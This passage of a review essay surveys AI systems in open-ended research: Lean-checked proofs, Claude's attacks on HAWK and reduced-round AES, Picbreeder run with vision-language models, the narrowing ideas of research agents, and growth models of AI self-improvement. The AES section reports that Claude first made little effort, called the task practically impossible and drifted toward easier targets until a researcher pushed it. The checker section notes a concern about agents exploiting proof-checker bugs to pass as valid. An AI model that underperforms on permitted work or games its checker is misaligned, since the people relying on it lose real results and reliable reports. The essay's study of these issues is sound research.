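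Most of these systems differ in how they choose which earlier programs to show the model. *LabBook* (2026) notes that the model still sees only a selected part of the archive each time. Some newer systems let an AI agent run the search instead. In Meta-Harness, which *AgentDiscover* describes, the agent can read every earlier attempt and decide what to change next. This gives the model more information, but it also removes the safeguard of a fixed rule, which keeps an unusual program in the search even if the model would have dropped it.

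### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

The largest discoveries of 2026 came from AI systems that reason at length and submit their work to a checker. These systems do not necessarily use an evolutionary archive, so their success is stronger evidence for the value of a checker than for any particular way of organising the search.

One result settled a question that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had raised more than fifteen years earlier. They asked whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of the data than an ordinary computer. They showed that it cannot, provided that a certain statement about polynomials is true. The polynomials take bits (0 or 1) as input, and their values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. *A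 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), gives this example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree.

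If a quantum algorithm reads its data T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial and repeat. Once no influential bit remains, the polynomial is almost constant, so the computer can estimate the probability that the quantum algorithm answers yes.

PSI set its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, to work on the conjecture, so people had supplied the conjecture, its exact wording and the reason it mattered. The system completed a proof on the third day, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. The proof builds on earlier ideas from several mathematicians. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August 2026 studied the proof and told PSI that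 it combines several lines of work "in a rather magical way".

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. He does not know how much PSI's system contributed beyond the model. The proof looks like an unusual combination of known techniques, which fits the pattern Uzzi and colleagues found in highly cited papers.

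### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it drew on decades of research to raise the share of zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

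Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes his account of how they divided the work. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that he had seen together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then got far ahead of him, supplying dozens of steps he found astonishing.

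The argument is based on Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis in which certain functions replace whole numbers. That proof relied on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers, so the new proof imitates it with a long chain of theta lifts, a known way to move between families of highly symmetric functions. Claude suggested that a sum over numbers up to X needs a chain of length √X, and Alpöge picked this as the step that would most surprise other mathematicians.

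The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Alpöge's expertise probably mattered. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required it. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

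It is harder to say how unusual the approach is. In a March interview quoted in Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said he expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Torres cites a number theorist who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Other experts cannot yet make sense of Alpöge's outline, so they cannot tell which parts are new. His own account suggests that the argument uses an old method in a setting where it had no obvious way to work. This is far from a typical answer, though Alpöge chose the setting.

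OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence that a model can depart from familiar approaches. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is very hard to compute an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years. She found that the proof invents a "completely new bizarre code" instead of using the codes that specialists knew. She also suspected that a proof with a more natural code may exist. If models could only follow the most familiar approach, the natural code would have been the more likely choice.

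### The HAWK and AES attacks

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that its designers submitted as a possible US standard for resisting attacks by quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified a faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in size to restore the intended security.

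The security of HAWK depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient method for finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find such a method. After reviewing this literature extensively, Claude found one, which led to an attack. The Anthropic researcher who oversaw the work chose the target and gave occasional advice, such as how to keep track of ideas, but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

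Two copies of the model investigated the key idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they agreed after exchanging messages. Copies of one model can therefore correct each other, at least when they can test their ideas with calculations. This weakens the sceptical argument that copies always share the same blind spots, although both copies had already thought of the idea.

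The same report includes a clearer case of a model held back by conventional opinion. Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best known attacks on weakened versions of AES, a widely used encryption method, with fewer than the full ten rounds of scrambling. Claude made little effort at first. It described the task as practically impossible because AES is the most studied cipher of its kind. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the instructions for its agents, telling them to look for new ideas.

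The researcher next asked for an attack on the seven-round version. Over three days, Claude drifted towards easy attacks and once tried to switch to another cipher. The researcher sent three more messages to keep it on the problem, none of which contained any cryptography. Claude then found a way to compare encrypted data that avoids having to guess a value with 256 possibilities. The comparison takes more work, so the net gain was a factor of 200 to 800.

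The attack extends a long line of similar ones, but by default the model didn't look for it. After a few sentences of encouragement, it did, so training had not removed the ability even though the model rarely used it. Gómez-Serrano noticed that AlphaEvolve also worked better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this". Neither case had control runs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the encouragement and how much from extra attempts.

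### Picbreeder with models in place of people

All these systems had a stated problem to solve. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without one. The researchers rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images with no set goal, and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

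In each session, an agent starts from random images or from one that an earlier agent published. It sees 15 images at a time and picks one or more as parents of the next 15. After 20 generations it publishes an image and gives it a title. Ten agents worked in parallel on a shared archive, and each run lasted 2,000 sessions. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with six runs for each setting.

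The researchers compared the results with images that people had published on the original site. One score measured how well the archive covered 1,824 common objects. Two others measured how widely the images and captions describing them were spread in embedding space. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Who chose the images | Common objects | Visual variety | Caption variety |
|---|---|---|---|
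| Random program | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, with full session history | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
| Model, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

By default, the model produced more recognisable images than random choice did, but hardly more variety. Its archives contained dozens of near copies of the same form, such as a fox or a fishbone. Replacing a quarter of its choices with random actions shrank the visual gap between the model's images and people's by about a third. More randomness than that made the images less recognisable.

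Giving agents different personalities helped most. A language model wrote 1,000 short descriptions of character traits, and each session used one. This closed about three-quarters of the visual gap and all of the gap in caption variety. However, 10% to 20% of the images in these archives were noisy, unrecognisable patterns. Earle and colleagues suspect that such patterns score well because many different captions fit them, which would make the match with people on caption variety partly an artefact.

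Visual variety did not rise steadily with memory. Agents that could see the previous turn produced more variety than those that saw only the current images (0.614 against 0.527). With ten previous turns, the score fell to 0.512, and several runs filled with nearly identical images of soda cans seen from above. The score rose again with the full history, but in that setting the prompt also asked agents to explain why their image was new.

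In the images' family trees, people also made larger jumps in meaning than the models did. One human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a model's line to a similar car went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then the car. The models kept returning to the same few images as starting points, even when random actions made the archive more varied.

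As in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, the comparison is partly between one model and a crowd, because probably thousands of people used the original site. There is also only one human archive, so nobody knows how much a second one would differ. But the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so greater capability did not solve the problem within this model family. The researchers also changed only one factor at a time, and they suggest that combining moderate randomness with many personalities might do better.

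### What the checker supplies

A model reviews its proposals using the same training that produced them, so it will often rate a familiar idea highly both when writing it and when reviewing it. An automatic checker applies a test that does not depend on that training. The proof checker Lean accepts a bizarre proof if every step is valid, and an attack that recovers a secret key works however strange it looked. A checker therefore lets a system keep an answer that the model itself rates as unlikely.

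Anthropic's attacks also show how much slower progress becomes when people have to check the results. A computer can confirm that the HAWK attack works by running it from start to finish. The attack on AES can't be checked this way because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, more than anyone can collect. Claude developed it in about a week, but two researchers who were not experts in cryptography needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

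A checker must also withstand a system that searches for its weaknesses. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports that AI models became good at finding bugs that year, including in Lean and other proof assistants. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. He built con-leche, one of the checkers that verified the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Few checkers in other fields could have such a guarantee.

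Even an exact measure of distance from the goal does not always lead a search there. Earle and colleagues recall that earlier researchers tried to re-evolve images from Picbreeder. A program that aimed only at the target image failed, although it could measure its distance from the target exactly. Keeping a varied collection of candidates helped, as novelty search did in the maze.

### Discovery without a checker

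Mathematicians had already decided that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and a standards competition had made HAWK worth attacking. To show fully open-ended discovery, a system would have to choose its own questions, and people would later have to find the results worth building on. Variety scores cannot establish that a system has done this, because noisy images in Picbreeder also raised them.

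Researchers could test whether models supply useful stepping stones by mixing images from human and model archives on Picbreeder, hiding their origin, and letting new visitors choose which ones to develop. After many sessions, they would count each image's descendants and measure how different those descendants are. If the models' images led to as many new forms as the people's did, the models would have supplied useful stepping stones even if their archives looked repetitive.

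A similar test in mathematics would ask a system to propose conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Lean could check the proofs but not whether the questions were interesting. To judge that, mathematicians could choose what to work on from a list of human and system questions without knowing which were which, and the researchers would check several years later which choices had led to further results. The test should also compare the system's first hundred questions with its last hundred. If the later questions are mostly variations on the earlier ones, the system's discovery is not open-ended, even if it can solve problems and pose some good ones.

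## Whether automated research agents keep producing different ideas

A research agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to propose an idea, write the code, run an experiment and choose what to try next based on the result. In the studies so far, agents keep proposing ideas throughout a run, but the ideas narrow to a few kinds. The cause could be the model's tendencies, the rules of the loop or the people who decide what the agent works on.

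### Thousands of ideas from one prompt

The first large comparison with people seemed to favour the model. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 language-processing researchers each write a proposal and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know the source rated the agent's proposals 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the people's 4.84. The people's proposals were probably not their best work, since most of them thought of their idea after joining the study and, on average, they placed it in only about the top 43% of their past ideas.

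The agent's proposals came from a much larger and very repetitive pool of ideas. For each of seven topics, the agent generated 4,000 short ideas. Its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid repeating them. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off as the agent continued.

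This test gets harder to pass as the pool grows. Suppose two different ideas on the same topic have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the similarity threshold. An idea generated after 2,000 others then has an 86% chance of being counted as a duplicate, even if it is new. The researchers chose the threshold after reading sample pairs, so many of the duplicates are probably real, but the count of 200 distinct ideas may be too low. The number of distinct ideas would also level off somewhat in a pool of 4,000 human ideas, but the study had no such pool for comparison.

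### Ideas after someone carries them out

The agent's advantage in novelty disappeared once people carried out the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

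| | Novelty | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ideas, before the experiments | 4.91 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| People's ideas, afterwards | 4.90 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Model's ideas, before the experiments | 5.78 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Model's ideas, afterwards | 4.73 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the people's ideas on every measure. The model's ideas also had lower final scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. An idea can look new because nobody has tried it, possibly because it doesn't work well. Counts of untested ideas therefore overstate how much useful variety a model provides. Both studies used a model from 2024.

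### A survey of 6,749 scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, covered far more fields and models. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a language model to extract each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. They discarded background text that revealed those hypotheses, then asked 26 models to propose new ones. The papers' authors each received five of the models' hypotheses and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their own willingness to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

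Nineteen of the models answered without reasoning first, and their hypotheses for the same paper were very similar, much like the chatbot answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. Five models that reason at length covered a wider range and differed more from one another. The data do not show conclusively whether these reasoning models' hypotheses covered as wide a range as people's.

None of the 26 models, including two agents that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses as often as people did. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or relationship, for example that a common treatment does nothing. Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose such hypotheses because scientists rarely publish null results. This can only be part of the explanation, because the human hypotheses also came from research papers, and a model that matched the literature would propose null hypotheses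 about as often as they appear there. Nobody asked the models for null hypotheses, so the result describes their default behaviour rather than what they are able to do.

The scientists were also biased toward hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. A one-point rise in a hypothesis's rated probability went with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.12 points for novelty. Training a model on these preferences could make its hypotheses more conventional, much as typicality bias does in ordinary preference fine-tuning. Social scientists gave the models' hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues think this may be because the social sciences have less consensus for a model to imitate.

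Automatic judges were a poor substitute for the scientists. Three models rated the hypotheses under the same instructions, but their ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35, and they scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale. When the researchers instead showed the models two hypotheses and asked which was more novel, the models agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, but their answers were unstable when the question was reworded. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a related finding that model-written reviews of papers focus less on novelty than expert reviews do.

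Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it did better, picking the more novel biology hypothesis 69% of the time. A model can therefore learn some of the scientists' taste, but it would probably also learn their preference for familiar ideas.

The same paper analyzes about 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share that reported no null findings had been falling, but rose after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. AI could explain the rise, but so could other changes in publishing. In the paper's simulation, a field learned much less when AI suppressed null results, but the simulation assumes this suppression and does not test for it.

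This study tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1, and none was newer than 2025. The clustering among the nineteen non-reasoning models is weak evidence about today's leading models, which reason before they answer. The shortage of null hypotheses is more likely to persist, since it also appeared in the reasoning models.

### Newer models and different starting points

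Newer models still repeat themselves when given the same request many times. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for solutions to 50 research problems. The 150 proposals for each problem typically drew on only seven or eight fields, even when the prompt told the models to look outside the problem's own field. Some of this repetition is reasonable, because the prompts asked for solutions and some of the problems have a standard one, such as AlphaFold for protein folding.

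The models produced more varied solutions when they had to find an analogy first. To do this, a model lists the objects in a problem and the relations between them, finds a problem in another field with similar relations, and looks there for a solution. In one case, a model compared a drug spreading from an implant to a chemical leaking from an underground tank, and proposed a program that simulates groundwater pollution. The effective number of different solutions was 173% higher than with a plain request and 90% higher than with the request to look in other fields. Human judges found the analogy-based solution more novel than one from the other-fields prompt in 78% of comparisons, and considered it reasonable 67% of the time.

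A model also repeats itself less when each request contains different information. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku short biographies and publication lists for 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. Using the same threshold of 0.8, they counted 22 distinct directions. This result does not contradict the heavy duplication among 4,000 ideas, because a set of 24 offers few chances for a match.

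With a larger group of 95 researchers, they generated several directions for each person, then chose among them with a penalty for resembling directions already chosen for others. The average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.608, compared with 0.663 when everyone got their individual best match. The directions suited the researchers almost as well. Some of the variety came from the researchers' different backgrounds, and an agent working alone would need another source for it.

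### Learning from experiments

An agent that can test its ideas can judge them by experimental results instead of ratings. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's ideas into code and runs many experiments in parallel. The two tasks were to improve a method for training a small model in mathematics and to train a small language model faster. In each round, some of the model's proposals combined earlier successes, and the rest had to differ from earlier ideas.

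Within ten rounds, this search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course (68.8%). It cut training time on the other task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but people had already reduced it to 2.1 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search continued, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet found the best mathematics method in the second round by adjusting the settings of an early discovery, and it kept returning to that discovery.

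The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas, rewarding each idea based on its experimental result. The average idea improved, but the best one did not, because the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement. The scoring rule may have contributed to this convergence. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, explains that an idea received no reward if its code failed to run.

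Suppose a simple idea always runs and reaches an accuracy of 0.50, while an ambitious one reaches 0.65 but runs only 60% of the time. If failed runs earn zero reward, the average rewards are 0.50 and 0.39, so training favours the simple idea. A laboratory that can run many experiments and needs only one good result should prefer the ambitious one.

### Varied edits but fewer kinds of change

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed agents over much longer runs. In each iteration, a model proposed a change to a program that trained or prompted a small language model. The system ran the new version for at most five minutes and kept the change if a test score improved. The four tasks were pretraining, instruction tuning, mathematical reasoning and prompt writing. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the changes.

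The researchers measured the variety of the changes in several ways, including these:

- **Surface variety** is the average amount of rewriting needed to turn one accepted edit into another, over all pairs among the last 20.
- **Semantic clusters** are groups of edits with a similar purpose. A model describes each edit in a sentence, a program groups the sentences by embedding, and the score is the number of groups that have gained a member recently.
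- **Mechanism entropy** is the entropy of the mix of recent accepted edits across nine categories, such as architecture, data and optimiser settings.

Surface variety hardly changed over 500 iterations, but the number of semantic clusters fell by 50% to 70%. On the instruction-tuning task, mechanism entropy fell from 1.76 to 1.18 by iteration 300, or from about 5.8 to 3.3 effective kinds of change. By iteration 200 of the pretraining task, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the optimiser or the schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. Many of these edits were tiny, such as extending a warm-up period from 200 steps to 220. On the instruction-tuning task, the same pattern appeared with two other models, with different editing software, and when people sorted the edits by hand.

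He et al. attribute the narrowing to feedback between the model and the loop. Suppose a model proposes small tuning changes and larger structural changes equally often, and the test accepts 40% of the tuning changes and 10% of the structural ones. Tuning then makes up 80% of the accepted changes. If the model is given this record and proposes changes in the same proportions, tuning makes up 94% of the next accepted batch. Training gives the model its initial tendencies, and the loop amplifies them. Mechanism entropy covers only accepted changes, so part of its decline may reflect what the test accepts rather than what the model proposes.

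Narrowing would do no harm if the agent had settled on the changes that matter most. To check whether it had, the researchers tested related abilities with audit tests that the proposing model never saw. On the reasoning task, for example, the loop's own test was a set of school mathematics problems, and the audit tests covered science questions and harder mathematics. After 300 iterations, only 38% to 49% of the improvement on the loop's own test carried over to the audit tests.

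Some loss is normal when the test changes, but this loss was unusually large. The researchers applied 12 changes from published training recipes one at a time, and on average 93% of the improvement carried over to the new test. For eight changes designed only to exploit the loop's test, the average was 11%.

The table shows results for the reasoning task in percentage points. The last column is the product of the first two.

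| | Gain on the loop's test | Share carried over | Gain on the audit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 11.7 | 38% | 4.4 |
| Higher temperature | 10.9 | 40% | 4.4 |
| Random choice among early proposals | 5.6 | 74% | 4.1 |
| Loop that steers towards variety | 11.5 | 74% | 8.5 |

Choosing at random from a fixed list of edits the model proposed at the start did almost as well on the audit tests as the ordinary loop. On the other three tasks, by the same calculation, random choice achieved 81% to 98% of the ordinary loop's audit gain. Adapting to 300 rounds of results therefore brought little improvement outside the loop's own test.

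Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 barely helped. The number of semantic clusters still fell by 61% on average across tasks, compared with 68% in the ordinary loop. He and colleagues had expected this because they think a higher temperature makes a model vary the details of its usual kinds of change but not try other kinds.

### Steering the loop towards unused kinds of change

Their remedy, called Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling, leaves the model alone and changes the loop in three ways:

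1. The model proposes eight changes at a time, and the loop favours kinds that were rare among recent accepted changes. Each kind's weight is 1/p, where p is its recent share, so a kind with a 5% share gets ten times the weight of one with a 50% share.
2. A memory holds descriptions of the last 200 accepted changes, and the loop rejects any proposal that is too similar to one of them.
3. Every ten iterations, the loop checks the audit tests. If the gain on its own test has moved too far ahead of the audit gain, it goes back to an earlier version of the program.

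With all three changes, the number of clusters fell by 21% instead of 68%, and the loop still gained 98% as much on its own test as the ordinary loop did. Because the remedy uses the audit tests, the researchers also ran a separate set of blind tests that no part of the system used. On these, 74% of the gain carried over, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop. With only the first two changes, which use no outside test, 67% carried over.

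Some of the restored variety follows from the design, since the memory filters out similar descriptions and the cluster count measures similarity in much the same way. The blind-test results are stronger evidence, because they show that the ordinary loop narrowed while useful changes remained, and that the same trained model could still propose them in the loop with the memory.

These were small experiments on a single machine, and most settings had only three runs. One run of the ordinary loop continued for 1,000 iterations and showed no sign that the agent would recover its variety by itself. It ended with about 2.6 effective kinds of change, and only 31% of its gain carried over to the audit tests. Agents with larger budgets and longer experiments may behave differently.

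### A ten-week architecture project

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) found a similar slowdown in a case study with longer experiments, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They had one agent spend about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. They prohibited the standard mechanism for comparing different parts of an image, so the agent could not simply follow known recipes. The agent ran about 100 experiments, one at a time, keeping each change that improved accuracy and discarding the rest.

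The agent's first change produced about 80% of the 27-point improvement on the first benchmark. In a later stretch of 29 ideas, only six improved the score, by an average of 0.17 points each. The agent still produced plenty of ideas, but most adjusted settings. The researchers then gave it access to scientific papers, allowed broader changes to the code and encouraged new mechanisms. Code changes rose from 5% of its ideas to 76%, and accuracy improved further. Because the researchers did all three at once, they could not tell which mattered most.

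After a bold idea failed, the agent also proposed only small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Near the end of the project, it added a successful new component and then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. It wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the agent's caution mainly to the workflow. Its rule of keeping only the best design can discard useful stepping stones, as in the search loops described earlier, so any agent would look cautious under it. The agent's retreat after failures is harder to explain by this rule, which determined which changes were kept, not which ones the agent proposed. But the agent also reread its log of past results, and a record of failed bold ideas may have made it less likely to propose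 more.

People supplied some of the later variety too. Before the last phase, the researchers asked for bold hypotheses and listed five possible directions, and the agent eventually tried a version of each. The study covers only one run and doesn't compare the agent with a human researcher on the same budget, who might have slowed down in the same way. The researchers also used their judgement, not an experiment, to separate the workflow's influence from the agent's own tendencies. Their judgement fits the finding in *Beneath the Diff* that changing only the loop restored much of the variety.

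### Who proposes the goals

In both of these studies, people chose the problem. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on developing a language model of that name, gives figures for how people and agents shared such choices in a large project. It covers 769 task records from 56 participants.

Agents proposed 64.6% of methods and parameters and at most 23.5% of goals, including cases in which they also made the final choice. An agent proposed the option and a person selected it in 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters and 16.9% of decisions about goals or scope. People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and 93.4% of decisions about goals.

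The developers write that most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already set, which they attribute to the limited range that a single agent explores. They also found that the same agent explored much more broadly when researchers guided it with their own questions and preferences.

How people divided the work could explain the figures equally well. The agents may have proposed few goals because nobody asked them to, since a team that has agreed on its goals has little reason to ask for new ones. Similarly, a new employee given a task doesn't usually set its scope. The participants also reported these decisions themselves, and they may have remembered their own contributions to a goal better than an agent's.

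Agents are doing more work per human instruction. Among 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 over four weeks in August and September 2026. If people keep choosing the research directions, the number of different directions will depend mainly on those people, even as the number of agents grows. If agents start choosing the directions, any narrowness in their own goals will matter much more.

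### A long-run measurement

A study could separate these causes by giving agents several research problems with hidden tests and letting them run thousands of experiments on each. Some agents would work in a loop that keeps only the best version, and others in a loop that keeps many. The researchers would also vary the model and the number of agents, and have teams of people work on the same problems with the same number of experiments. Judges who did not know where each idea came from would group similar ideas. They would count only ideas that improved the hidden test scores, so that mistakes and rewordings would not count as variety.

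The main result would be how the number of distinct working ideas, D, grows with the number of experiments, n. A simple model of this growth is

D = c × nᵇ

where c and b are constants. If b is 1, doubling the experiments doubles the ideas, and if b is 0, further experiments add nothing. Running a hundred times as many experiments would produce about 40 times as many ideas if b is 0.8, but only 2.5 times as many if b is 0.2. Researchers should estimate b separately for longer runs and for larger numbers of independent agents. A long run can narrow because the agent keeps reading its own history, whereas independent agents would repeat one another mainly because they share a model.

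The value of b could be low because the problem has few good solutions left, rather than because of a limitation of the agent. To check this, the researchers could pass on the best version from a stalled run and see what is needed to find more ideas that work.

| What finds further working ideas | Likely reason for the stall |
|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the model without the earlier history | The agent was following its own record too closely |
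| The same model in a loop that keeps several versions | The loop discarded useful starting points |
| A different model | The first model had blind spots of its own |
| Only people | The models share the same blind spots |
| Nothing that the researchers try | The problem has few good solutions left |

None of these runs would let the agent choose its problem. To test how agents choose problems, a laboratory could adapt the blind comparison of mathematical questions proposed earlier. Before anyone had fixed a direction, it would ask agents and staff separately to propose its next projects, then fund some proposals from each group.

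## What narrow output would mean for forecasts of rapid self-improvement

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and then improve themselves faster and faster. Much of the expected speed comes from running thousands of copies of a research agent at once, so these forecasts depend on how much each extra copy adds. If the copies keep proposing the same few kinds of idea, each extra copy adds less. Even so, AI has sped up AI research so far, with people choosing most of the goals. Researchers have barely begun to measure how much narrow output slows progress.

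### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes the loop behind these forecasts. An AI system that could do all of AI research would develop a better system, which would develop a better one still. Better software could keep the loop going on existing hardware, even though better chips take time to make, as sceptics often point out. If a new algorithm halves the computing power that an agent needs, the same chips can run twice as many agents to look for the next improvement.

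A simple growth model shows where variety enters. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and N the number of researchers working in parallel:

growth rate of A = c × N^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant, λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, N grows in proportion to A, so

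growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

The loop speeds up if λ is greater than β. If β is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%. If λ is instead 0.2, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%, so the software keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate.

A growth rate that keeps rising in this way produces hyperbolic growth, which in theory reaches infinity in a finite time. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that friction slows real systems long before then. Nobody knows when this slowdown would happen in AI research.

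Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that forecasters of rapid self-improvement lack the evidence for their strong growth assumptions, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they needed more labour and capital to keep up that pace.

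This example can also support forecasts of rapid self-improvement. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity by about three million. If research effort had grown as fast as capacity, it would have far exceeded the eighteenfold increase that the industry needed. So the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't necessarily stop self-improvement, as long as the extra effort isn't mostly repetition.

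Forecasters commonly apply a similar test to AI, which Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. They compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the loop should accelerate once the algorithms themselves supply the researchers. In the model above, the ratio of algorithmic growth to input growth settles at λ/β.

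But past researchers were people with different training and opinions. If copies of one model duplicate one another's work more than people do, their λ is lower than the historical one, and the test is too optimistic. With β at 0.3, a λ of 0.5 for people gives a ratio of 1.7, which passes the test, but a λ of 0.2 for the copies would give 0.7, which fails it.

### What 10,000 copies are worth

In the growth model, N researchers working in parallel count as N^λ. At a λ of 0.5, 10,000 copies count as 100, and at 0.2 they count as about 6. Doubling their total contribution takes four times as many copies at 0.5 and 32 times as many at 0.2.

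Shared errors give a second way to see the loss. Suppose each copy estimates how much a proposed change will improve a model, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r. The average of N such estimates is as accurate as the average of

N / [1 + (N − 1) r]

independent ones. If r is 0.01, 10,000 estimates are worth about 99 independent ones.

| Copies | Count at λ = 0.5 | Count at λ = 0.2 | Independent estimates at r = 0.01 |
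|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 | 99 |
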